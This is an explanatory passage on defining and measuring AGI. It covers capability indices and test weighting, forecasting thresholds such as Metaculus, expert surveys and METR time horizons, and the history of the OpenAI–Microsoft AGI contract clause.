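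Chojecki scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten "axes". Several, such as memory and planning, resemble Hendrycks's abilities. Others concern what a system gets done, including its autonomy, tool use, control of a body and economic output. He argues that people usually define AGI by results, so a model of human cognition is a useful guide but not enough.

Each axis has a lower and an upper anchor instead of a representative human baseline. The lower anchor might be the performance of a well-tuned language model working alone, and the upper anchor that of a team of experts. If the anchors are 40% and 80% success, a system that succeeds 50% of the time scores (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25. A system at or below the lower anchor scores zero.

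The overall index is a weighted geometric mean of the scores on the ten axes, so a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero, unless the testers give that axis no weight or replace zeros with a small positive number. A chatbot with no body, for example, could score zero for embodiment.

To reach a level, a system must pass numerical thresholds on the axes. It must also show how much its capability grows for each unit of resources it decides to use for self-improvement, and show that it can keep working and expand what it does without people. Chojecki measures self-improvement by comparing the system with a frozen copy. If the system's score rises from 60 to 70 after it revises itself, while the copy's rises from 60 to 63 because the second round of tests was easier, the revision is credited with seven points.

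Gates can be set high for memory and low for hearing, which would deal with the case of the deaf scholar. But they bring back the sudden jumps of named levels. If the gate for memory were 60%, a system that improved from 5% to 59% would stay at the same level, and one more point could raise it to the next. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, and so has not yet shown whether its levels would predict anything about real systems.

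### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A person's score on an intelligence test indicates more than their ability to answer its questions because human abilities go together. For example, a child who can't tell letters apart will not be able to write an essay. GPT-4, however, earned full marks for writing but no credit for letter-and-word tasks, such as counting the "r"s in "raspberry". Language models read text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they can learn to write without relying much on spelling.

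This is a serious problem for anyone inferring a machine's general ability from a few human tests. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another, and machines may be uneven in ways that no person is. There is some evidence of a common factor in AI systems too. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 papers that found that many capabilities rise together with the amount of computation used in training. But this doesn't show that one ability helps with another, because it could simply mean that companies with more money produce models that are better at most things.

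The letter test was still informative, because GPT-4 also lost points for proofreading, where the same weakness matters to users. A test designed for people can reveal a real fault in a machine even if it doesn't measure the same ability in both. It is safer to treat a score as a measure of performance on the tasks tested, and to check separately whether it predicts anything else.

A good score can also come from memorised answers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or using similar ones to see whether the score drops. Burnell and colleagues prefer private tests, although other researchers find it harder to spot mistakes in these.

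Neither precaution shows that a system with a high score will do good work. Burnell and colleagues say that the links between the faculties in their framework and real-world performance still need evidence, and that a company should test a system on the job it will do. A hospital that wants to automate appointment booking will learn more from supervising the system's bookings for a month than from a cognitive profile, though the profile might help explain why the system repeatedly loses track of cancellations.

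### Equal weights are a choice

Giving each ability ten points treats speed on simple tasks as equal in importance to reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three counted for 5% each and the other seven shared 85%, it would score just under 49%.

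Different weights would also change GPT-4's score, but no set of weights could put it above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities. The claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 therefore does not depend on the weights, although the claim that it was 57% of the way to AGI does.

The weights within each ability are also unequal. In the test of retrieval from long-term memory, six points are for fluency, such as quickly listing uses for a pencil, and four are for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 got four points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts. An employer would probably give more weight to avoiding invented facts, since an assistant that invents a clause in a contract is a bigger problem than one that comes up with few ideas. DeepMind's profiles have the same difficulty, because the testers still have to combine many task scores into one score per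 faculty.

A different view of intelligence can change the weights much more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but bases half of its generality score on the senses and movement, on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. The other half is the average of four kinds of reasoning. A perfect reasoner without a body would get 50% for generality, but would lose no points for lacking a body on Hendrycks's scale.

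Aguilera Briones points out that the designers cannot rewrite the theory's list of abilities to suit a favourite system. But they still choose how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight and combine the results. He argues that they need to disclose these choices because each could change a verdict.

A low total score also doesn't guarantee that a system is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an AI able to carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids, or to create a pandemic, could arrive before AGI, so a regulator who waited for a system's score to approach 100% could act far too late.

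### Tools and harness

A psychologist would not allow a calculator in a test of mental arithmetic. It is harder to decide which tools to exclude when testing an AI system, because developers build search engines, calculators and note-taking into their products. The software that handles a model's memory, tools and context is called a harness, and it can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that let it keep its reasoning between moves, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

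Hendrycks and colleagues decide for each test whether to allow tools. They switch off search for commonsense questions but allow it for current affairs, since the training data of a model trained last year won't include the result of this year's election. The model's settings also matter. They tested GPT-5 in its automatic mode, and note that it often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. A slower setting might score higher on reasoning but lower on speed.

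DeepMind's researchers favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that if a system can look up historical events on the internet, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its ability to search. They leave the decision to the designers of each test, but ask that the people in the sample at least get the same tools.

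Suppose an assistant saves notes on every conversation to a file, then searches the file the next morning and correctly recalls an address its user mentioned the day before. Burnell and colleagues say they care how well a system keeps track of information over time, not how it does so, and would presumably count this as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues write that looking things up in a database is no substitute for a memory that learns from experience, so a grader who followed them might give the assistant little or no credit. Memory storage is worth ten points, and graders could disagree about all ten even if they agreed on what the assistant did.

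## How forecasters have used AGI thresholds, 2020 to 2026

A forecaster who puts a date on AGI has to specify what would count as its arrival, or nobody can later tell whether the forecast was right. Since 2020, forecasters have based their thresholds on lists of tests, descriptions of jobs, a vote among experts, and the length of the tasks a model can finish. Their central estimates have ranged from 2026 to 2164. Some of that spread comes from different expectations about the speed of progress, but a lot of it comes from how the thresholds are worded.

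### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. In 2020 it opened two questions that journalists and researchers still quote, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. Each lists tests that a single system must pass. The criteria for "weakly general" AI come from that question's original version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The betting site Manifold reproduces the criteria for "general" AI in its own question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

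| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, awarded in a chatbot contest | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to catch it out |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Scores 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and at the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam | Scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad multiple-choice exam |
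| Practical skill | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and assembles a detailed model car from the instructions |

The system has to be unified enough to explain, for example, how it reached an answer in the exam, so a bundle of separate programs doesn't qualify.

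These criteria are far more specific than "most cognitive tasks", but someone still has to judge whether a system meets them. The weakly general question can resolve through a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers". If people dispute the result, Anthony (2020), the user who wrote the question, and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

Because one system must pass every test, the threshold can't be met until a system passes the hardest one. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by some year. If the chances are independent, it has a 41% chance of passing all four (0.8⁴). In reality, a system that passes one test is more likely to pass the others, which raises the combined chance, but that chance cannot exceed the chance of passing the hardest test.

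The hardest test may never be run, because AI developers have little commercial reason to spend 100 hours of play on an Atari game from 1984. The best models of 2026 are far beyond school mathematics, but the criteria also allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably exceeded that limit. The forecasts are therefore partly predictions of whether anyone will set up the tests and whether the judges will be lenient.

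The community's median forecasts have moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The median for weakly general AI had once been much earlier. The Decoder reported it as January 2026, about 25 years sooner than forecasters had expected in early 2020, but that month passed with the question still open. Between the end of August 2025 and late October 2026, the median moved about four and a half months later. Nearly 14 months passed in that time, so the expected wait still fell from about 20 months to about ten, and a journalist could accurately report either that forecasters had pushed AGI back or that they thought it was closer.

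The forecast for general AI changed more abruptly. On 4 September 2026, a reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave Metaculus's median date for AGI as February 2033. If the reader meant the general AI question, the median had moved more than two years earlier within eight weeks. Forecasters may have been reacting to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing the day before the comment, but the medians alone can't show why they changed their minds.

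In Metaculus's October 2026 figures, a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI fell before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. The question resolves to the date on which a qualifying system first became public, so some forecasters may have thought that one already existed but that the judges had not yet recognised it. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take after weakly general AI, and the median answer is 28.1 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030. Taken literally, this puts superintelligence ten months before the median date for general AI. This is partly because medians from separate questions can't be reliably added, especially when about 1,800 people answer one and 357 the other. It is also partly because the general AI question requires assembling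 a model car, which a system could fail to do even if it surpassed everyone at intellectual work.

The forecast date also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. The Manifold market, which resolves by the same criteria as the general AI question, showed an expected date in 2036. An expected date is a mean, so a small chance of a very late arrival can make it much later while barely changing the median. Metaculus's forecasts are skewed in this way, with a lower quartile less than three years before the median and an upper quartile almost six years after it.

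### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the next two surveys, which 738 people answered in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

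Most respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude things for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. In both cases, respondents were forecasting when automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it.

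Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
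|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the two dates should be nearly the same. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. They point out that the people asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case is likely to give a later date than someone who is asked about "every task" and pictures a typical one. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

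Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, contrary to the survey's definition. If specialists can read the phrase that way, busy researchers answering a survey probably can too.

The form of the question affects forecasts even when the threshold stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents in how many years the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the probability after fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For high-level machine intelligence, the half who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while the half who named probabilities put it 34 years away.

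Yet one large difference in wording seems to have had no effect. A 2019 survey by another team, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a lower threshold, requiring machines collectively to do only "almost all" economically relevant tasks. Its respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, about the same as in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. Dropping the hardest few per cent of tasks should bring the date forward, perhaps by a long way, so the similar dates suggest that many respondents were forecasting a general idea of human-level AI rather than the survey's exact definition.

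Forecasts of specific achievements have been steadier. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, researchers' dates for 32 concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay, moved earlier by an average of one year. The date by which they expected AI to be able to do every task moved earlier by 13 years, and the date for every occupation by 48. ChatGPT launched during that period, and researchers seem to have revised their long-term expectations of AI much more than their near-term ones.

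The surveys cover people who publish, and frontier AI companies publish less than they used to. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample underrepresents researchers at those companies. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The answers were more than 18 months old when it published the results.

### A vote among experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of AI specialists, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting competitions. For a wave in April and May 2026 it wrote one of the most precise definitions of AGI that any forecaster has used. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

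- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The definition uses professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better AI assistants. It resembles the Expert level of DeepMind's matrix, but it requires 90th-percentile performance in every occupation it covers, while DeepMind requires it only on most tasks. A system that outperformed nine in ten accountants, lawyers and programmers would not qualify if it fell short as a diplomat.

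The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that a system had met these conditions, not when a system would meet them. The institute can resolve this question clearly by polling its own panel, but the forecasts also include the time experts take to notice and accept the evidence.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

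News reports tend to omit the assumption that AGI will arrive before 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, and the conditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 50%, then the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which happens around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the two dates for experts. These figures are rough, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

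Even this careful definition appears in two versions. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the system in the AGI question as one that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a much higher standard than the 90th percentile. A reader who relied on the footnote would think the experts had forecast when something close to superintelligence would arrive.

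The Forecasting Research Institute also had the panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks inventions by how rarely one so important comes along. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10, which includes the rise of humans, an 11% chance. The institute reports that the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Averaging is easier to defend here than on DeepMind's scale because each step from level 7 to level 9 marks a technology about ten times rarer, although the "epoch" that defines level 10 has no definite length.

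The answers differ greatly under a looser definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks that differ from its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, says that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years.

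A sample of 103 is too small to support strong conclusions, and the answers came five months later, after a summer of rapid progress. But a person could give both sets of answers without contradiction, because today's best systems arguably do a wide range of intellectual work as well as a trained person but do not outperform 90% of professionals in every desk job.

### Dates from the companies

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the description includes intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and Anthropic often calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This threshold is high, so different definitions cannot explain the early date. Anthropic co-founder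 Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the forecast was still roughly the company's view.

Anthropic's threshold is Nobel laureate ability, which is well above the 90th percentile of a profession, but only in "most" disciplines, while the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold covers every occupation. That narrower coverage surely doesn't make Anthropic's threshold easy enough to explain a difference of more than 20 years between the forecasts. Anthropic expects much faster progress than the institute's median expert does.

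Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried to make Anthropic's description checkable, though it doubted that the company would be right. The effort was worthwhile because the original wording is open to very different interpretations. By early 2027, Anthropic could cite a model that solves problems no Nobel laureate has solved, and a critic could reply that the same model can't run a laboratory for a year.

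Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, a definition that is harder to satisfy with a few spectacular results. In May 2023 he thought AGI might be only a few years away, perhaps within a decade. In March 2025 he expected it in five to ten years, and in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade. All three statements are compatible with a date of around 2030, but only the one from 2026 gives a fixed date and a probability. A forecast of "five to ten years" refers to later dates if it is repeated in a later year.

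DeepMind researchers have also made a forecast using the company's own levels. In the 2025 safety paper that introduced the name "Exceptional", they considered it plausible that developers would build an Exceptional AGI by 2030. The level has no list of tasks, so people could still disagree in 2030 about whether the forecast had come true. OpenAI set deadlines for building an AI research intern and an automated researcher, rather than for reaching its own stages, which have no pass marks.

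In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester announced that "competent AGI", the first of its four stages, had arrived. It suggested that clients ask what they would do if "independent AGI" appeared the following year, and added that this was a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible. That is wrong, given Anthropic's forecast and the Metaculus median, which was once January 2026.

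### Time horizons

A system either meets each of these thresholds or does not, so forecasters have little to extrapolate from until it does. METR, the non-profit that later reviewed Anthropic's pace of development, uses a continuous measure instead, called the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

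Unlike levels, time horizons are measured in units of time, so forecasters can estimate how long they take to double. METR's data from 2019 to 2025 gave a doubling time of about seven months, while several estimates from 2026 are closer to four months.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, was three hours and six minutes. The 50% horizon may be the relevant one for someone who can check the work and try again, but anyone who needs it done right the first time will care more about the 80% horizon.

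METR could say only "at least" because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring a model's limit requires tasks that the model fails, and METR had too few long tasks. Adding more is expensive. Timing three people on each of ten tasks that take a working year would mean paying for 30 years of skilled labour, and models would have improved by the time the results came in.

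A forecaster can still extrapolate beyond the ceiling. If a model's horizon is *H* hours and doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches *T* hours is:

*d* × log₂(*T* / *H*)

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. A 16-hour horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach one working month and 7.0 times to reach one working year. The table also gives the results for 80% success, starting from Mythos's 3.1 hours.

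| Threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month, 50% success | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| One work-year, 50% success | 28 months | 49 months |
| One work-month, 80% success | 23 months | 40 months |
| One work-year, 80% success | 37 months | 65 months |

The rows show how forecasts vary with the definition of AGI, and the columns show how they vary with the pace of progress. At a four-month doubling time, someone who requires only a work-month at 50% success expects AGI almost two years before someone who requires a work-year at 80%, even though they agree about the technology. Two people who both require a work-year at 80%, but expect doubling times of four and seven months, have forecasts 28 months apart. They disagree about the technology, and new measurements could settle that disagreement.

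Forecasters can also arrive at nearly the same date while disagreeing about the speed of progress and the success rate required. One who expects fast progress and requires 80% success on a work-month task gets 23 months, while one who expects slow progress and requires only 50% gets 24. Their disagreement would become apparent when one of them had to decide whether to rely on the system.

The calculation depends on the starting figure of 16 hours, which is a lower bound. The true horizon might have been 32 hours, which would shorten each of the 50% results by one doubling time. The calculation also depends on a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, starting at four months, seven doublings would take about 38 months instead of 28. If each took 10% less time than the last, because AI was speeding up AI research, they would take about 21 months.

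It also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. METR's tasks have clear instructions and outcomes that can be scored. Over a year of work, a programmer also has to find out when the customer wants something different from what was first requested. None of the dates in the table is a date for AGI, because a model with a one-year horizon in software could have a much shorter one in law or nursing administration.

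A shared unit makes it possible to ask different groups the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Because all three groups were given the same threshold, their answers reflect a disagreement about pace.

The experts' two forecasts also imply very different rates of progress. When the survey began, in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and they expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Their forecast of eight hours by the middle of 2030 implies a doubling about every 34 months after that. It seems more likely that they answered the two questions separately, and were more cautious about the one that sounded more dramatic, than that they expected progress to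 slow sharply in 2027. Mythos reached three hours and six minutes on METR's chart before the survey closed.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

A time horizon does not tell a forecaster what happens when a model reaches it. The AI Futures Project tries to connect the two with a sequence of milestones, each of which it defines by comparison with people:

1. An *automated coder* can do all the coding at a leading AI company.
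2. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of the company's AI research.
3. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
4. A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
5. An *artificial superintelligence* is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

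The project has also offered a more practical version of the test for an automated coder, which is whether the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test depends on how much the whole system is worth to a company with money at stake, so nobody has to draw up a list of tasks. But no company faces that choice, and outsiders would have to guess which option it would pick.

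In the forecast, an automated coder speeds up the research that produces an automated researcher, which then speeds up everything after it. The project's model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress an automated coder would require, then simulates how much research speeds up as AI does more of it. A modest change in the date of the first milestone can therefore shift the dates of all the later ones.

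The milestones that use "twice as much" assume a scale of ability with equal steps, and nobody has such a scale. Ability could be measured by how much faster the best researcher finishes a project or by how many more good ideas she has, and these measures would set the threshold for superintelligence at different levels.

Forecasters also disagree about how much reaching a milestone would speed up progress. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted the acceleration and social effects in several hypothetical situations. Conditional questions like these let forecasters predict what a threshold would do without having to agree on when it will arrive. METR ran the survey because people who accept the same measurements of AI's research ability still draw very different conclusions from them.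 Some expect AI that automates its own research to transform the economy, while others expect bottlenecks elsewhere to offset most of the gain.

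## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to April 2026

For nearly seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended when OpenAI reached AGI. A disagreement about whether AGI had arrived could therefore have cost one of them many billions of dollars. The companies changed the terms more than once, and in April 2026 they stopped making them depend on AGI.

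### What AGI would have ended

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. In July it announced that it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Co-founder Greg Brockman said in Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would not do so against its mission.

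The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Like the Charter, the contract was therefore ambiguous about which humans the system must outperform and at how much work.

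By 2023 OpenAI stated on its website that its non-profit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. According to VentureBeat, an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", which covered only earlier technology. OpenAI presented this exclusion as a way to keep AGI for the non-profit and for humanity. On that wording, if OpenAI's next model had been AGI, Microsoft would have been left selling obsolete models while OpenAI offered the better one elsewhere.

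The board had six members, three of whom worked for OpenAI. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer for technology companies, told VentureBeat that OpenAI meant to protect the decision by ensuring that most directors held no shares in the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual but lawful for a board to decide something so specific. He thought a "big dispute" was possible because Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict directly with the non-profit's.

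Later that month the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that he had objected to two possible new directors because of their ties to competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, later joined the board. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Microsoft had some influence over who sat on the board that could end its rights, though Nadella may not have been thinking about the AGI clause.

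### A test worth about $100 billion

In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement contained a financial test for AGI (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to make that much money.

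The maximum existed because OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the company's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire. If most of the $100 billion was Microsoft's, the test meant that OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay Microsoft nearly everything it was owed. This was a reasonable condition for an investor to request, but it had little to do with intelligence.

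The test concerned the *ability* to generate profit, which is harder to measure than profit itself. The reported wording also included no time limit, and a system that earned $5 billion a year would take 20 years to earn $100 billion. OpenAI could have used a sales forecast to argue that it had met the test, and Microsoft could have objected that the profit had to be earned first. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

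Profit also depends on competition. If three companies built equally brilliant systems and kept undercutting one another's prices, all three might earn less than $100 billion. A company with a mediocre chatbot might still reach that figure through a very successful advertising business.

### The clause becomes a bargaining chip

The clause gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, but it also made OpenAI harder to invest in. According to Data Center Dynamics, the Financial Times reported in late 2024 that OpenAI was discussing whether to drop it. OpenAI wanted data centres that could cost at least $100 billion, and an investor paying for them would expect access to the best model trained in them. Altman told a conference that OpenAI had not known at the start how much capital it would need, and would otherwise have "picked a different structure".

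During the 2025 negotiations, Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Windows Central suggested that Microsoft could sue, alleging bad faith, but might then face a long court case. Because Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models, even a case it won could have been expensive.

In June 2025 WIRED reported that these tensions had extended into an argument inside OpenAI about the unpublished paper "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Some of WIRED's sources thought the paper's claims could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. OpenAI replied that the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages and terminology, and that the document was not a scientific research paper.

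The sources' concern is plausible whatever the document's scientific merits. If OpenAI had published a scale that put its best model at the second of five levels, then declared AGI a few months later, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted the scale to dispute the declaration. Explaining in advance how it would judge AGI would have limited OpenAI's right to decide when the threshold was met.

Both chief executives publicly played down the term AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* quotes Nadella in February 2025 calling a self-declared AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and Altman in August calling AGI "not a super useful term". Nadella's view suited Microsoft, which stood to lose from a declaration of AGI, but Altman's is more surprising because the term still gave OpenAI leverage.

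### The expert panel

The companies signed a non-binding memorandum on 11 September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and a full agreement on 28 October. The new terms required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Previously, OpenAI alone could decide, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI still had to make the declaration. If it had stayed silent about a model that most experts considered AGI, nothing in the published terms would have let Microsoft or the panel force a decision on whether the model was AGI.

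The October agreement also made it less important whether OpenAI had reached AGI, since Microsoft would now keep its licence to OpenAI's models even after AGI. The table compares the October terms with those that replaced them six months later.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
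| Exclusive rights for Microsoft and its cloud service, Azure | Until AGI | Ended, though products normally ship first on Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Until AGI is declared | Not mentioned |

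The October column contains three triggers: AGI itself, a declaration of AGI, and the panel's verification. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had disagreed, the payments would have continued, but the limits on Microsoft's computing power might have lapsed. The contract may have been more precise than the public summary.

The companies did not publish the panel's criteria or name any members, and their announcement did not say who would appoint the experts or how sure they had to be. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it and Microsoft stated jointly that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The contract therefore defined AGI, but outsiders could not tell whether the definition still involved $100 billion. The old test referred to a maximum profit, which no longer existed after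 the October restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns.

An expert panel seems a clear improvement on a decision by one of the parties. But AI experts are better placed to judge what a system can do than whether the jobs it does well add up to "most economically valuable work". That second question is partly about the economy and partly about what the contract means, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help much with either.

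### Dates and a cap

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of new terms. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

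The announcements mention neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and noted that The Verge came to the same conclusion. I think they are right about the clause's commercial effects, because AGI could no longer stop the payments and Microsoft had no exclusive rights left to lose. The announcements don't mention research methods either, so the panel may still have a role there.

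The companies did not disclose the cap. The figure in Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) comes from one unnamed person with knowledge of the deal. According to The Information, OpenAI had originally agreed to pay 20% of its revenue, which could have come to $135 billion through 2030, so the cap would save it $97 billion. At that rate, $135 billion in payments corresponds to $675 billion in revenue, and OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue.

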